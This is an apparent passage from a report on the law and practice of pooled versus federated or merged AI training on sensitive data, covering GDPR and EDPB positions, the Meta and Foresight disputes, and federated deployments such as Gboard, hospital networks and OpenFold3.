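### When the answer depends on who holds the information

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (September 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether the same information can be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code instead of a name, and only the Board could link the codes to people.

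The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. The coded comments remained personal data for the Board, which could identify their authors. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the protection nor identify the authors another way, such as by checking the comments against other information. The ruling concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does, and courts are supposed to interpret the two the same way.

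The judgment does not mention AI models. If its reasoning applies to weights, B's model could be personal data for B, which can compare the model's outputs with its own records, but not for a university laboratory that knows nothing about B's patients. However, Deloitte had no key, whereas a combiner can try to extract data from the model file it already has. To benefit from the ruling, the combiner would need evidence that extraction fails or that it could not link the extracted data to anyone.

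A promise not to attack the model would help, but how much is unclear. The Court regards a means of identification as not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Bürgler argues that illegality alone does not rule out a method, and a contract is weaker than a legal prohibition.

The ruling's value to the hospitals is also limited, because information that can identify people once it reaches a third party counts as personal data for that transfer and for what the third party does with it. If the laboratory sends the merged model to A, and A has treated some of B's patients, A may be able to recognise them even though the laboratory could not. In that case, the laboratory would be passing on personal data. Publishing the model would expose it to everyone whose knowledge might let them identify patients.

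Second, B may have to tell its patients about the combiner. The CJEU's press release *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) explains that the duty to tell people who may receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data, not on what a later recipient can identify. The Board should therefore have named Deloitte as a possible recipient even if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. By the same reasoning, B should tell its patients about the combiner if the weights are personal data in B's hands.

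### Receiving one unlawfully trained model

Suppose B had no legal basis for training on its 30,000 records, and the combiner has already merged B's model with the other two. The EDPB's opinion describes three scenarios for unlawfully trained models but does not discuss merging, so applying them here is an inference. The opinion also does not analyze the special rules on sensitive data, which could make the position stricter for health records.

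In the first scenario, the model retains personal data and the controller that trained the model goes on to use it. B is in this position. The combiner could be too if it planned the training jointly with the hospitals, because it might then share responsibility for the original breach. Regulators would decide case by case how far the breach affects later use. If the later use relies on legitimate interest, the breach counts against that use when the regulator balances the interest against the patients' rights.

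The second scenario, in which a different controller acquires a model that retains personal data, fits an independent combiner best. The combiner would then have a duty to check how B trained the model. The EDPB mentions checking the source of the data and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement, and it expects more thorough checks where the risks to the people concerned are greater. For hospital records, a one-line assurance from B would probably not be enough. The combiner could ask for B's legal basis, ethics approval and data-protection impact assessment before accepting the model.

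In the third scenario, the controller makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it further. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not affect it. A combiner that hoped to achieve this by averaging three models to dilute B's contribution would have to prove that the result was anonymous, since the EDPB does not accept a bare assertion. Even then, it would have received and processed B's separate model before the merge.

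Regulators can respond with fines or a temporary restriction. They can also order a controller to erase the unlawfully processed data or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether the controller can put things right by other means, such as retraining. Merging offers an unusually cheap remedy here. In the earlier example, one weight was 0.60 at A, 0.40 at B and 0.90 at C, and the weighted average was 0.57. Without B, it is

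$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.90}{0.7} \approx 0.64.$$

The combiner can repeat this for every weight without new training, as long as it has kept A's and C's models. It therefore has a reason to keep them, but if they are personal data, it may keep them only as long as it needs them. Federated learning has no such simple fix, because after the first round A and C train from an average that already includes B's contribution.

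National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites a provision of Italy's data-protection code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules. The Hamburg authority is far more lenient and holds that a developer's unlawful training does not affect whether someone else's use of the model is lawful.

### Erasure requests

A patient may also ask hospital C to delete their data after C has sent its weights. If the GDPR entitles the patient to erasure, C must delete the record and, under Article 19, tell the recipients of the data unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Whether C must also change the model depends again on whether the weights contain the patient's personal data. The Hamburg DPA would limit the request to the AI system's inputs and outputs. Under the EDPB's test, the request could also cover the model itself if the model is not anonymous.

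Removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult. Bürgler considers retraining after each request commercially unviable and prefers filters that suppress the person's details in the output. That works for a chatbot the controller operates itself, but a combiner holding the weights can run the model without the filter. Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning" techniques to remove the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch. According to Bürgler, these techniques usually need the training data or a record of the whole training process, and the server in federated learning has neither. Research on unlearning in federated learning has therefore concentrated on removing an entire party's influence.

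If the models were trained separately and merged once, C could fine-tune the public model again on its remaining 9,999 records and send the new weights to the combiner, which could repeat the merge. Only C would need to retrain, which should take much less computation than retraining a pooled model on all 100,000 records. But the combiner would also have to replace every copy of the merged model, and it cannot recall copies that strangers have downloaded.

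### Exporting weights under the American bulk-data rule

The United States has approached the same question as a matter of national security. In January 2025 the Department of Justice published a rule in the Federal Register, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It restricts deals that would give access to sensitive data on large numbers of Americans to "countries of concern", including China and Russia, or to people and companies connected with them ("covered persons").

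The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) includes an example about an AI model. The American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data. The chatbot can reproduce those data in its answers, although disclosing them is not its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. This transaction is prohibited even though the licence does not mention the data, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could use the chatbot to obtain them.

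The example concerns access gained by asking a model questions. Sending the weights gives the recipient at least as much access, so an American hospital that sent a model with the same weakness to a Chinese combiner would probably break the rule too. But under the example, licensing a chatbot does not necessarily involve access to the training data, so a model that cannot disclose its data might be exportable. Because the rule covers what the exporter should have known, a hospital has good reason to test its model before sending it and to keep the results.

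Removing names from the records beforehand would not exempt them, because the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025) includes anonymised, de-identified and encrypted data once they cover enough people. Records that are no longer subject to HIPAA can therefore still fall under this rule.

A European combiner with no such connections faces lighter conditions. If the weights give it access to bulk data and the deal counts as data brokerage, the American hospital's contract must forbid the combiner to pass the data on to a country of concern or a covered person. The hospital must also report any breach within 14 days of learning of it. A combiner that planned to publish the merged model would struggle to keep to those terms. A company also cannot avoid the rules by licensing a "derivative algorithm" in order to get at the training data, because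 another official example treats this as prohibited evasion.

### Describing and checking data that the combiner never saw

Even if the weights are anonymous, the combiner may have to account for the data used to train them. The EU's AI Act places most of its requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. A combiner that released the three hospitals' model as its own diagnostic product would normally be the provider.

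Article 10 of the Act requires the provider to examine the training data for possible biases and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The technical documentation must also describe the data's origin and main characteristics, and how the developers selected and labelled them. Providers of general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 53 to publish a summary of their training content. Bürgler points out that the Act's drafters mainly had centralised training in mind. Recital 69, in the Act's introductory text, approves of bringing algorithms to the data, but Article 10 does not explain how a provider should check records that it cannot see, even though the provider remains responsible for the final model.

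The combiner would have to rely on the hospitals for most of this. Each could complete the same data sheet on the number of patients, their ages and sexes, the scanners used, the dates and the labelling method. Each could also test the merged model on its own patients and report the error rates for different groups. If the model missed twice as many tumours in women as in men at C, the combiner would learn this without seeing a scan. Bürgler describes a method that computes such group results cryptographically and adds noise to protect individuals. That protection matters at C, where the figures for a rare disease would describe only five people.

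The hospitals could also make mistakes or present their data too favourably. Recital 67 of the Act allows providers to use outside specialists to verify data governance, so an auditor could inspect the records at each hospital and report to the combiner. The contract could require this inspection before the hospital sends its weights and, where data-protection law permits, require the hospital to keep the exact training set long enough for a later investigation.

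The provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data must also sign a declaration that the system complies with EU data-protection law. The EDPB warns that regulators need not accept this declaration as proof. A combiner that signs one would be relying partly on what A, B and C had told it, so it would need their answers in writing.

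## What happened when organisations tried to pool data: cases, interviews and economic studies

Two recent disputes show how these rules work in practice. Meta wanted to train AI on what Europeans had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, and researchers in England trained a model called Foresight on the health records of about 57 million people. In both cases the data was already in one place, so nobody had to persuade reluctant organisations to share it, and people objected instead to its new use.

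### Meta and its European users' public posts

Meta's Dublin subsidiary, which runs Facebook and Instagram in Europe, already held all the data it wanted to train on. The data included posts, comments, photos and videos that adults had made public since opening their accounts, and their conversations with Meta's chatbot. Meta planned to combine data from both networks into one training set.

Meta informed Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) of its training plans in March 2024 and told users in June that training would begin on 26 June. Regulators and consumer groups objected, and Meta postponed the start. The *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) recounts that the DPC, which is the lead regulator for Meta because of the company's Dublin office, then asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models that arrived in December. Until then, even the regulators were unsure of the law. Hamburg's authority,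 HmbBfDI (2024), described the legal basis for the training as an open question.

Meta revised its plan, offering clearer notices, more time to object and an easier objection form inside the apps. It promised to remove some identifying details and to filter both the training data and the model's answers. The Data Protection Commission did not forbid the training, but it required a report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. The new start date was 27 May 2025, eleven months after the date Meta had first announced.

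Two weeks before that date, the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. It argued that Meta had not shown that the training was necessary and proportionate, as the legitimate-interest basis requires, and that the training set would contain sensitive data in breach of Article 9. It also argued that mixing data from the two networks broke the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms. The court rejected all three arguments on 23 May, the day after the hearing.

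The argument based on the Digital Markets Act came closest to challenging pooling itself. The Act bars a platform like Meta from combining personal data from two of its services unless the user consents. The judges took "combining" to mean linking one person's Facebook data with the same person's Instagram data, as an advertiser might do to build a profile. They did not think it covered putting partly de-identified fragments from both networks into an unstructured training set. They acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and that they could not consult the Commission or the EU's Court of Justice in urgent proceedings.

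On necessity, Verbraucherzentrale NRW proposed that Meta use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with the chatbot. Meta had the burden of proof, but in urgent proceedings it only had to show that its account was more likely than not. The judges found no alternative that was reliable enough. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, they had no doubt that the training needed large amounts of data, which nobody could reliably anonymise in full. They also thought Meta probably needed these particular posts to adapt its assistant to regional habits. Three hospitals could not count on the same result, because separate training is the first alternative a court would consider for them. It was not an obvious alternative for Meta, which held all the data.

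The court then weighed Meta's interest against its users' interests. It decided that people could expect this use only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. For older posts, which made up most of the material, the judges relied on the right to object, and they considered about six weeks' notice long enough. They admitted that this did not help people who appear in someone else's photo, since only the account holder can object, and that schools and clubs with institutional accounts could not object at all. They also accepted that a model might memorise personal data and that removing it later is difficult. Meta said it would leave deleted data out of future training, so the information would gradually fade. The court considered the remaining intrusion fairly small, partly because the posts were already public and search engines could find them.

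The court's reasoning on Article 9, which bans processing sensitive data, is more open to challenge. The judges were sure that the training set would contain such data, and under the Court of Justice's case law a single sensitive item can bring a whole undivided dataset under the ban. People who publish details of their own illness give up that protection, but they cannot give it up for a friend whose illness they mention. For such third parties, the Cologne court drew on a 2019 judgment on search engines and held that the ban takes effect only when the person asks for their data to be removed, at least if the developer was not looking for sensitive data. It reasoned that otherwise nobody subject to the GDPR could train generative AI on mass data, which the EU's lawmakers could not have wanted.

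But the Court of Justice had already refused to make the ban depend on whether a controller was seeking sensitive information. The Cologne judges said a full trial would have to consider referring the question to that court. Hospitals could not use the argument anyway, because they would be collecting health data on purpose.

The ruling settled only the urgent case. In noyb's *Meta AI* (2025), Max Schrems pointed out that a claimant has to prove much more to win an injunction than to win an ordinary trial. A full trial would also be harder for Meta, which would have to convince the judges fully on the question of necessity. The hearing had also revealed that Hamburg's regulator had opened an urgent procedure to make its Irish counterpart stop the training. The Hamburg regulator dropped the procedure on the day the training was due to start. According to Digital Policy Alert, it had concluded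 that a measure for Germany alone would not resolve the differences between European regulators. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, later told Computer Weekly that his office still believed the training should stop. At that point the consumer groups had not yet brought their main cases.

A second attempt failed that August. A Dutch foundation had applied for an injunction on 27 June, a month after the training began, and the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) ruled that anyone who waits that long cannot claim urgency. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful, but it commented on Meta's admission that the model might, with very low probability, output personal data about private individuals. If the model can output such data, the judges wrote, the data are certainly in the model. This contradicts the Hamburg authority's 2024 position that language models store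 no personal data. The remark was not needed for the decision and is not binding, but other claimants can quote it. The law may change before a full trial settles these questions, because the Council text that noyb opposes would confirm legitimate interest as a basis for AI training.

### Foresight and England's health records

The researchers who built Foresight, at University College London and King's College London, worked under much tighter controls. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the de-identified records covered more than 10 billion medical events, such as diagnoses, admissions and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the team started from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released publicly. They trained it to predict the next event in a patient's history,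 much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

All of this took place inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system open only to approved researchers. The records and the trained model stayed there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but, according to NHS England, could not see the data, the model or its outputs. Because the collection was so large, the team could study minority groups and rare diseases, which smaller datasets often miss.

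NHS England ran the environment, but family doctors (GPs) are controllers of their own patients' records. The joint IT committee of two bodies that represent GPs, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs, wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The GP data had been collected for Covid-19 research, and the doctors' leaders said they had not known it was being used to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, warned in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that patients need to trust that their data is not being used beyond what they have permitted.

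NHS England agreed in early June 2025 to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). Neither a court nor the regulator had ordered the pause. In July 2026 the NHS England page still described the project as paused, although nobody had edited the page for a year.

According to the Dutch outlet ICT&health, the researchers believed that pandemic exemptions covered them because they were using Foresight only for studies related to Covid-19. This justification could only be temporary, because the team also hoped to extend the model beyond Covid-19 and to add doctors' notes, laboratory results and scans. Members of the public had been involved in the project's approval process, but the GPs' committee complained that nobody had consulted an advisory board of doctors.

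The secure environment addressed the risk of someone stealing or misusing the records, but it did not settle whether anyone had permission to use them for this purpose, which was what the doctors were asking. Training a separate model at each practice and merging the results would not have settled that either, though it would have required each practice's cooperation, so the GPs would have known about the project from the start. The resulting model would probably have been worse, because a single practice sees very few cases of most diseases.

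England was still pursuing pooling despite the pause. Pulse reported that NHS England was about to instruct GPs to make data available to another secure platform, OpenSAFELY, for research unrelated to Covid-19. A government-commissioned review had also called a central system for access to GP data the country's "highest data priority".

### What experts expected from federated learning

Doubts about the law can stop a project before it begins, so they may never appear in news stories about public disputes. Interviews are one way to learn about them. Lieftink, dos S Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes*, spoke to 14 experts in April and May 2021, seven in federated learning and seven in the GDPR. Five of them then joined a panel to discuss the preliminary findings. The questions followed the GDPR's basic principles, such as data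 minimisation and accuracy.

All the experts thought federated learning helps organisations follow the rule against keeping data longer than necessary, since nobody has to create and store another copy. They also agreed that it exposes less data than pooling. Several believed that it gives a data holder more control over what the data is used for. A hospital can approve training one particular model, whereas someone who receives a full copy of its records could use them for other analyses too. Most expected federated learning to lower the risk of a massive data breach.

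They were less certain whether the GDPR applies to what the parties exchange. Many said this has to be judged case by case, and one GDPR specialist said the results of an algorithm often still count as personal data because someone might link them back to individuals. Only a few experts mentioned that a model may memorise records. One of them thought the benefits the others described depend on adding protections such as differential privacy. Others warned that these protections can make a model less accurate or cost too much at the scale public health requires.

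The experts also worried about data quality, since the central team has to rely on each data holder to check its own records and describe them properly. Several concluded that federated learning requires more trust between participants than ordinary research does, because responsibility for the data is spread among them.

The most useful finding may be that the two groups knew little about each other's field. Six of the seven federated-learning experts had no experience with the GDPR, and six of the seven GDPR experts had none with federated learning. A hospital that asks its lawyer whether a federated-learning project is allowed may therefore get a cautious answer simply because the lawyer has never seen one. Lieftink and colleagues warn that this gap could slow adoption of federated learning.

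The study records the opinions of a narrow group. Half the participants worked in the Netherlands, including six of the seven GDPR experts. No new arguments came up after the eighth interview, so the researchers probably heard most of this group's views, but those views could still be wrong. The interviews took place more than three years before the EDPB's opinion on AI models, and they did not specifically cover patients' rights, such as erasure. Enthusiasm for federated learning has since grown. Jacquemin (2026) notes in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* that people still often promote it as a privacy technology because patients' records stay local, and that this has encouraged policymakers' interest in it, including for the European Health Data Space.

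### What the GDPR did to firms' data use

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) measures how tens of thousands of ordinary firms reacted to the law. The working paper uses a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data the firms stored and how much computing they did each month from 2015 to 2021.

The researchers compared EU firms with similar American firms in the same industry, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. This design, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law, so any gap that opens afterwards is the law's effect. By this estimate, after two years the EU firms stored 25.7 per cent less data and did 15.4 per cent less computing than they would have without the GDPR.

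These figures are relative to American firms, so an EU firm could fall behind and still store more data than it did before the law. If an American firm and an EU firm each stored 100 terabytes before the law, and the American firm then grew to 200, the estimate would put the EU firm at about 149.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how much more expensive the law had made data. They could not see compliance costs directly, so they inferred them from the balance between data and computing. If the law adds a fraction $\tau$ to the cost of data, and other prices and technology stay the same, their model implies

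$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} = (1+\tau)^{-\sigma},$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the ratios of data to computing before and after the law, and $\sigma$ measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. In software they put $\sigma$ at 0.44, which is low. A fall of 10 per cent in the ratio would then mean that data had become about 27 per cent more expensive, because firms that can hardly do without data cut back only when the price rises a lot.

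The GDPR raised the cost of data by an estimated 22.4 per cent on average, with increases of 28.1 per cent for software firms and 15.3 per cent for manufacturers. Larger firms saw smaller increases. Total production costs rose by only 0.62 per cent in software and 0.08 per cent in manufacturing, because data make up a small part of what firms spend. Across EU firms in the industries studied, the increase still totals an estimated €18.1 billion a year.

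The researchers checked several other explanations. The results were similar when they left out firms that used more than one cloud provider, since those firms might have moved their data elsewhere. They were also similar for start-ups alone, which rarely have their own servers.

For pooled training, the study's main limitation is that it measures how much data firms store, so a shop that deletes old customer logs can look the same as a company that abandons a joint AI model. Deleting unneeded logs may be what the law intended, so a fall in storage is not necessarily a loss. The sample excludes multinationals, and the cost estimates omit lost innovation and the benefits of privacy. Most of the study period came before the current boom in generative AI, which has given firms a new reason to keep data.

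Earlier research, as Demirer and colleagues summarise it, mostly points to less activity after the GDPR. Investment in technology ventures fell, more apps left the market, developers created fewer new ones, and websites received fewer visits. However, one study found no short-term effect on internet infrastructure, and another found that the average value of data for advertising had risen.

### How often "infeasible" means forbidden

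None of this evidence gives a percentage. The two disputes that made the news are not a representative sample, and they may leave out the clearest prohibitions, because a hospital whose lawyers can find no Article 9 exception will probably drop the project before anyone outside hears of it. Such a project would not appear in the cloud records either.

In the available evidence, delay, expense and doubt are much more common than a ban. Meta lost eleven months and had to change its plan, but neither the regulator nor the courts stopped it. Foresight's pause lasted longer, and began because doctors questioned a permission that NHS England thought it had. The firms in the cloud study kept storing data, at a higher cost. For ordinary commercial data, "infeasible" therefore usually seems to mean slow, costly or uncertain. Health data are different because a prohibition applies unless there is explicit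 consent or a law that allows the research.

A project team that calls pooling infeasible should say which of these obstacles it faces, because training a model where the data is already held does not remove all of them. It would have done little to settle the dispute over Foresight, which was about what the data was used for. If legal uncertainty deters a hospital from pooling its data, its lawyers may be just as unsure about sending out a model trained on that data.

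## Systems in use that train where the data is: phones and hospitals

Google researchers proposed federated learning for phones in 2016. Since then hospitals, drug companies and American government laboratories have used it to train models without pooling their data. Participants must exchange model updates with a server over many rounds, which some data holders cannot do.

### Federated averaging

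*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic method, federated averaging. A training round with hospitals A, B and C has four steps.

1. The server sends the current joint model to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for an agreed number of passes.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights to the server.
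4. The server averages the weights in proportion to the number of records: $w_{new} = 0.6\,w_A + 0.3\,w_B + 0.1\,w_C$.

The average becomes the starting point for the next round. When millions of phones are available, the server picks a random group for each round, because extra phones beyond a certain number add little.

In the earlier example, one weight started at 0.50 and moved to 0.60 at A, 0.40 at B and 0.90 at C, which gave an average of 0.57. If each hospital had taken only one training step, using all its records, pooled training would have produced exactly the same number. Suppose each step is 0.1 times the gradient, in the downhill direction. The three gradients must then have been −1, +1 and −4. The gradient on the pooled records is their weighted average,

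$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-4) = -0.7,$$

so pooled training would also have moved the weight up by 0.07.

Taking only one training step per round requires many rounds. McMahan and colleagues mention a model for recognising handwritten digits that needed 50,000 training steps. In their method, each party therefore takes many steps before it reports back, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. The result no longer exactly matches pooled training, because each hospital's model drifts towards whatever suits its own patients. The next round can correct some of the drift. All three hospitals start again from 0.57, and if that is too low for C's patients, training on C's records raises it again.

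### Secure aggregation

In plain federated averaging, the server sees every party's update. McMahan and colleagues warned that an update can be revealing. For example, in a simple text model with separate weights for each word, the weights that change show exactly which words the user typed.

Secure aggregation, which Google researchers published in 2017, is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Each pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In this example, each hospital has already multiplied its weight by its share of the records. Hospitals A and B agree on 5.20, A and C on 1.75, and B and C on 3.10.

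| Hospital | True contribution | Masks | Number the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | +5.20 +1.75 | 7.31 |
| B | 0.12 | −5.20 +3.10 | −1.98 |
| C | 0.09 | −1.75 −3.10 | −4.76 |
| Sum | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |

The server gets the correct average without learning any hospital's weight. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a masked number looks random. They also need a way to remove the leftover masks when a phone loses its connection during a round.

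Secure aggregation gives weak protection in small groups. If B and C both cooperate with whoever runs the server, they can subtract their own contributions from the sum and recover A's. An attacker would need far more accomplices to isolate one phone among thousands. Secure aggregation also does not limit what the sum itself reveals, and differential privacy is used for that. Faults are harder to trace too, because the server cannot see which party sent a bad update.

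### What a phone can handle

McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and only in a few training rounds a day. They assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less. Phones also hold very different amounts of data, because some people type hundreds of messages a day and others hardly any, and no one person's messages are typical of the whole population. Charging times can skew the training too, since people who write American English plug in their phones at different hours from people who write British English.

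Large models are harder to train on phones. A language model with 3 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and training all the weights needs at least another 6 GB for the gradients. A common workaround is to freeze the model and train a small add-on, for example one with 20 million weights. The phone still has to hold the frozen model in memory, but it exchanges only the add-on.

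| | Full model, 3 billion weights | Add-on, 20 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer | 6 GB | 40 MB |
| 100 rounds, both directions | 1.2 TB | 8 GB |
| One upload at 1 MB per second | 100 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 100 uploads at 1 MB per second | About 7 days | About 67 minutes |

These totals are for a device that takes part in every round. A phone that joins three rounds out of 100 transfers 3 per cent as much, but that is still 36 GB, which is a lot of data for a keyboard update. The add-on is manageable, at 8 GB for all 100 rounds or 40 MB if the phone sends it once, though a phone without the frozen model must first download that model, which is 6 GB.

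### Google's keyboard

The best-known federated system trains the language models in Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, which suggest words and correct typing errors. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 Google had trained and released more than twenty of these models with differential privacy. Their privacy budgets, which cap how much any one user can affect a model, ranged from 0.2 to 2 on the zCDP scale, where lower numbers mean stricter limits. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation, so for the others users had to trust Google not to inspect the updates their phones sent to its server.

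*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports how well this worked for a Japanese model trained over 3,000 rounds in 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. In that time, 35.5 million phones at some point had enough battery while charging and connected to Wi-Fi, but only 8.5 million of them, or 24 per cent, contributed anything. Another 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or when few others were, so the model learned from a skewed sample of users.

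Google has since replaced this system with one in which the phones no longer do the training. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once to Google's servers. The data can be decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a server whose contents the operator cannot read and which can prove what software it is running. Before uploading, the phone checks that the programs allowed to use its data appear in a public log, where outsiders can inspect them. Google's 2023 paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues) had already suggested that trusted execution environments might play a larger role as AI models developed.

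Because the data are already on the server, Google no longer has to wait for phones to become available. It collected 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese model in about six days and used all of them. It can also space out each phone's contributions. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system might have used the same phone up to eight times, while the new one used each phone at most three times. Google can therefore add less noise for the same level of privacy.

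Daly and colleagues then tested an English model from the new system on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. People typed as fast with the new model as with the existing one and corrected suggestions about as often. The new model had a privacy budget of 0.215, against 0.641 for the existing one, and took three weeks to train instead of two months.

Google still calls this federated learning, having redefined the term in 2024 around users' control of their data. But what people type now leaves the phone and the training happens in one place, so it is closer to pooled training on protected hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions of this hardware, called trusted execution environments, have known security weaknesses. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million weights, one three-hundredth the size of the 3-billion-weight model in the table.

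Gboard's history is mixed evidence for training where the data is. Google successfully trained Gboard's models on millions of phones for years, then found that it could get better privacy and faster training by moving the data off the phones in encrypted form. A hospital that is forbidden to disclose its records may be unable to do the same, because the records would still leave the hospital, even though they were encrypted.

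### Hospitals

*Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection* (2022) describes the largest hospital project, in which researchers at 71 sites on six continents trained a model to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The sites had 6,314 cases in total, an average of only 89 each. Each site kept its own scans and prepared them in a common format.

Few projects have come close to that scale. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) compares the main medical platforms and distinguishes installing the software from training with it. All 38 German university hospitals have installed one of these platforms, but its published federated training used 582 lung scans from six of them. Garcia-Dias and colleagues tested their own platform, FLIP, at one site in Britain and one in Thailand, using synthetic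 chest X-rays. They also cite a review of 107 healthcare studies, only ten of which reported a real deployment across separate clinical sites.

Software is part of the problem. In that review, 78 of the 107 studies used custom-built systems, which other hospitals cannot easily reuse. The public software platform behind the brain-tumour federation has been dormant since 2023, and four of the eight general-purpose federated-learning engines that Garcia-Dias and colleagues examined are no longer viable open-source projects.

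The evidence on accuracy is more encouraging. Garcia-Dias and colleagues rely on a systematic review of 160 articles containing 8,149 head-to-head comparisons. Pooled training did better than training across sites in 78 per cent of comparisons on measures that depend on a cut-off, such as the share of patients a model classifies correctly, but in only 51 per cent on measures of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Where both approaches were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Models trained at a single hospital were usually worse. Where the local model was not good enough for clinical use, training across sites raised the results by a median of 7.6 to 27 points, depending on the measure.

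A loss of about one point would weaken the three hospitals' legal case that pooling is necessary. But real deployments are rare, so many of these comparisons probably come from simulations in which researchers split one dataset among imaginary hospitals. These simulations leave out practical problems, such as hospitals going offline or recording diagnoses in incompatible formats.

### Five drug companies

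The best-documented recent deployment is in drug discovery, where the data are trade secrets and mostly not personal. Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (October 2025) reported that AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda planned to improve OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein with another molecule, such as a drug, attached to it. The model came from a group led by researchers at Columbia University.

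The main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, the Berlin company that ran the federation. Apheris says the five partners contributed more than 20,000 private structures.

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that each company ran 16 high-end AI chips inside its own computing environment for close to a month. After every ten training steps, each company sent an update of about 2 GB, and none could continue until all five updates had arrived. A delay of 24 seconds per round at one company would add 40 minutes over 100 rounds, and if one company could not run at all, everyone stopped. The partners had to reserve the same month of computing time, pass five separate security reviews and agree on one data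 format. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (2026) considers agreeing on the format the hardest part, because the companies' files differed so much in naming and annotation.

The companies tested the joint model on 1,056 private structures kept out of training. DeepTech reports the results, including those of Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the comparison.

| Model | Good prediction of the contact area | Molecule in the right place |
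|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Joint model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The joint model also did better than any version that a single company had fine-tuned on its own data, so the companies gained from working together. To check that the improvement did not come from newer public data, the team trained another model on the same public data without the private structures, and it did clearly worse than the joint model.

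These are the project's own results, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests because the structures are secret. DeepTech notes that the team has not tested the model on public benchmarks or against the newest competing models. Nobody could train a model on the pooled data for comparison, so it is unclear how much accuracy the companies lost by keeping their data apart. Still, three of the five have joined AstraZeneca in a follow-up project to predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins, which suggests they found the first one worthwhile. An earlier federation of ten drug companies, MELLODDY, ran from 2019 to 2022 and brought only modest improvements.

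### What repeated exchange requires

All these projects had a trusted coordinator, software that worked at every site and a way for the parties to take part at the same time. American government laboratories found the timing especially difficult. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on chemistry tasks at four supercomputer sites. The sites had reserved their machines for the same period, and after eight rounds the joint model did better than any site's own model. In a smaller study without reservations, jobs went through each site's ordinary queue and could wait longer than the training took. Cloud services have no such queues, but participants still drop in and out, and each round has to wait for the least available one.

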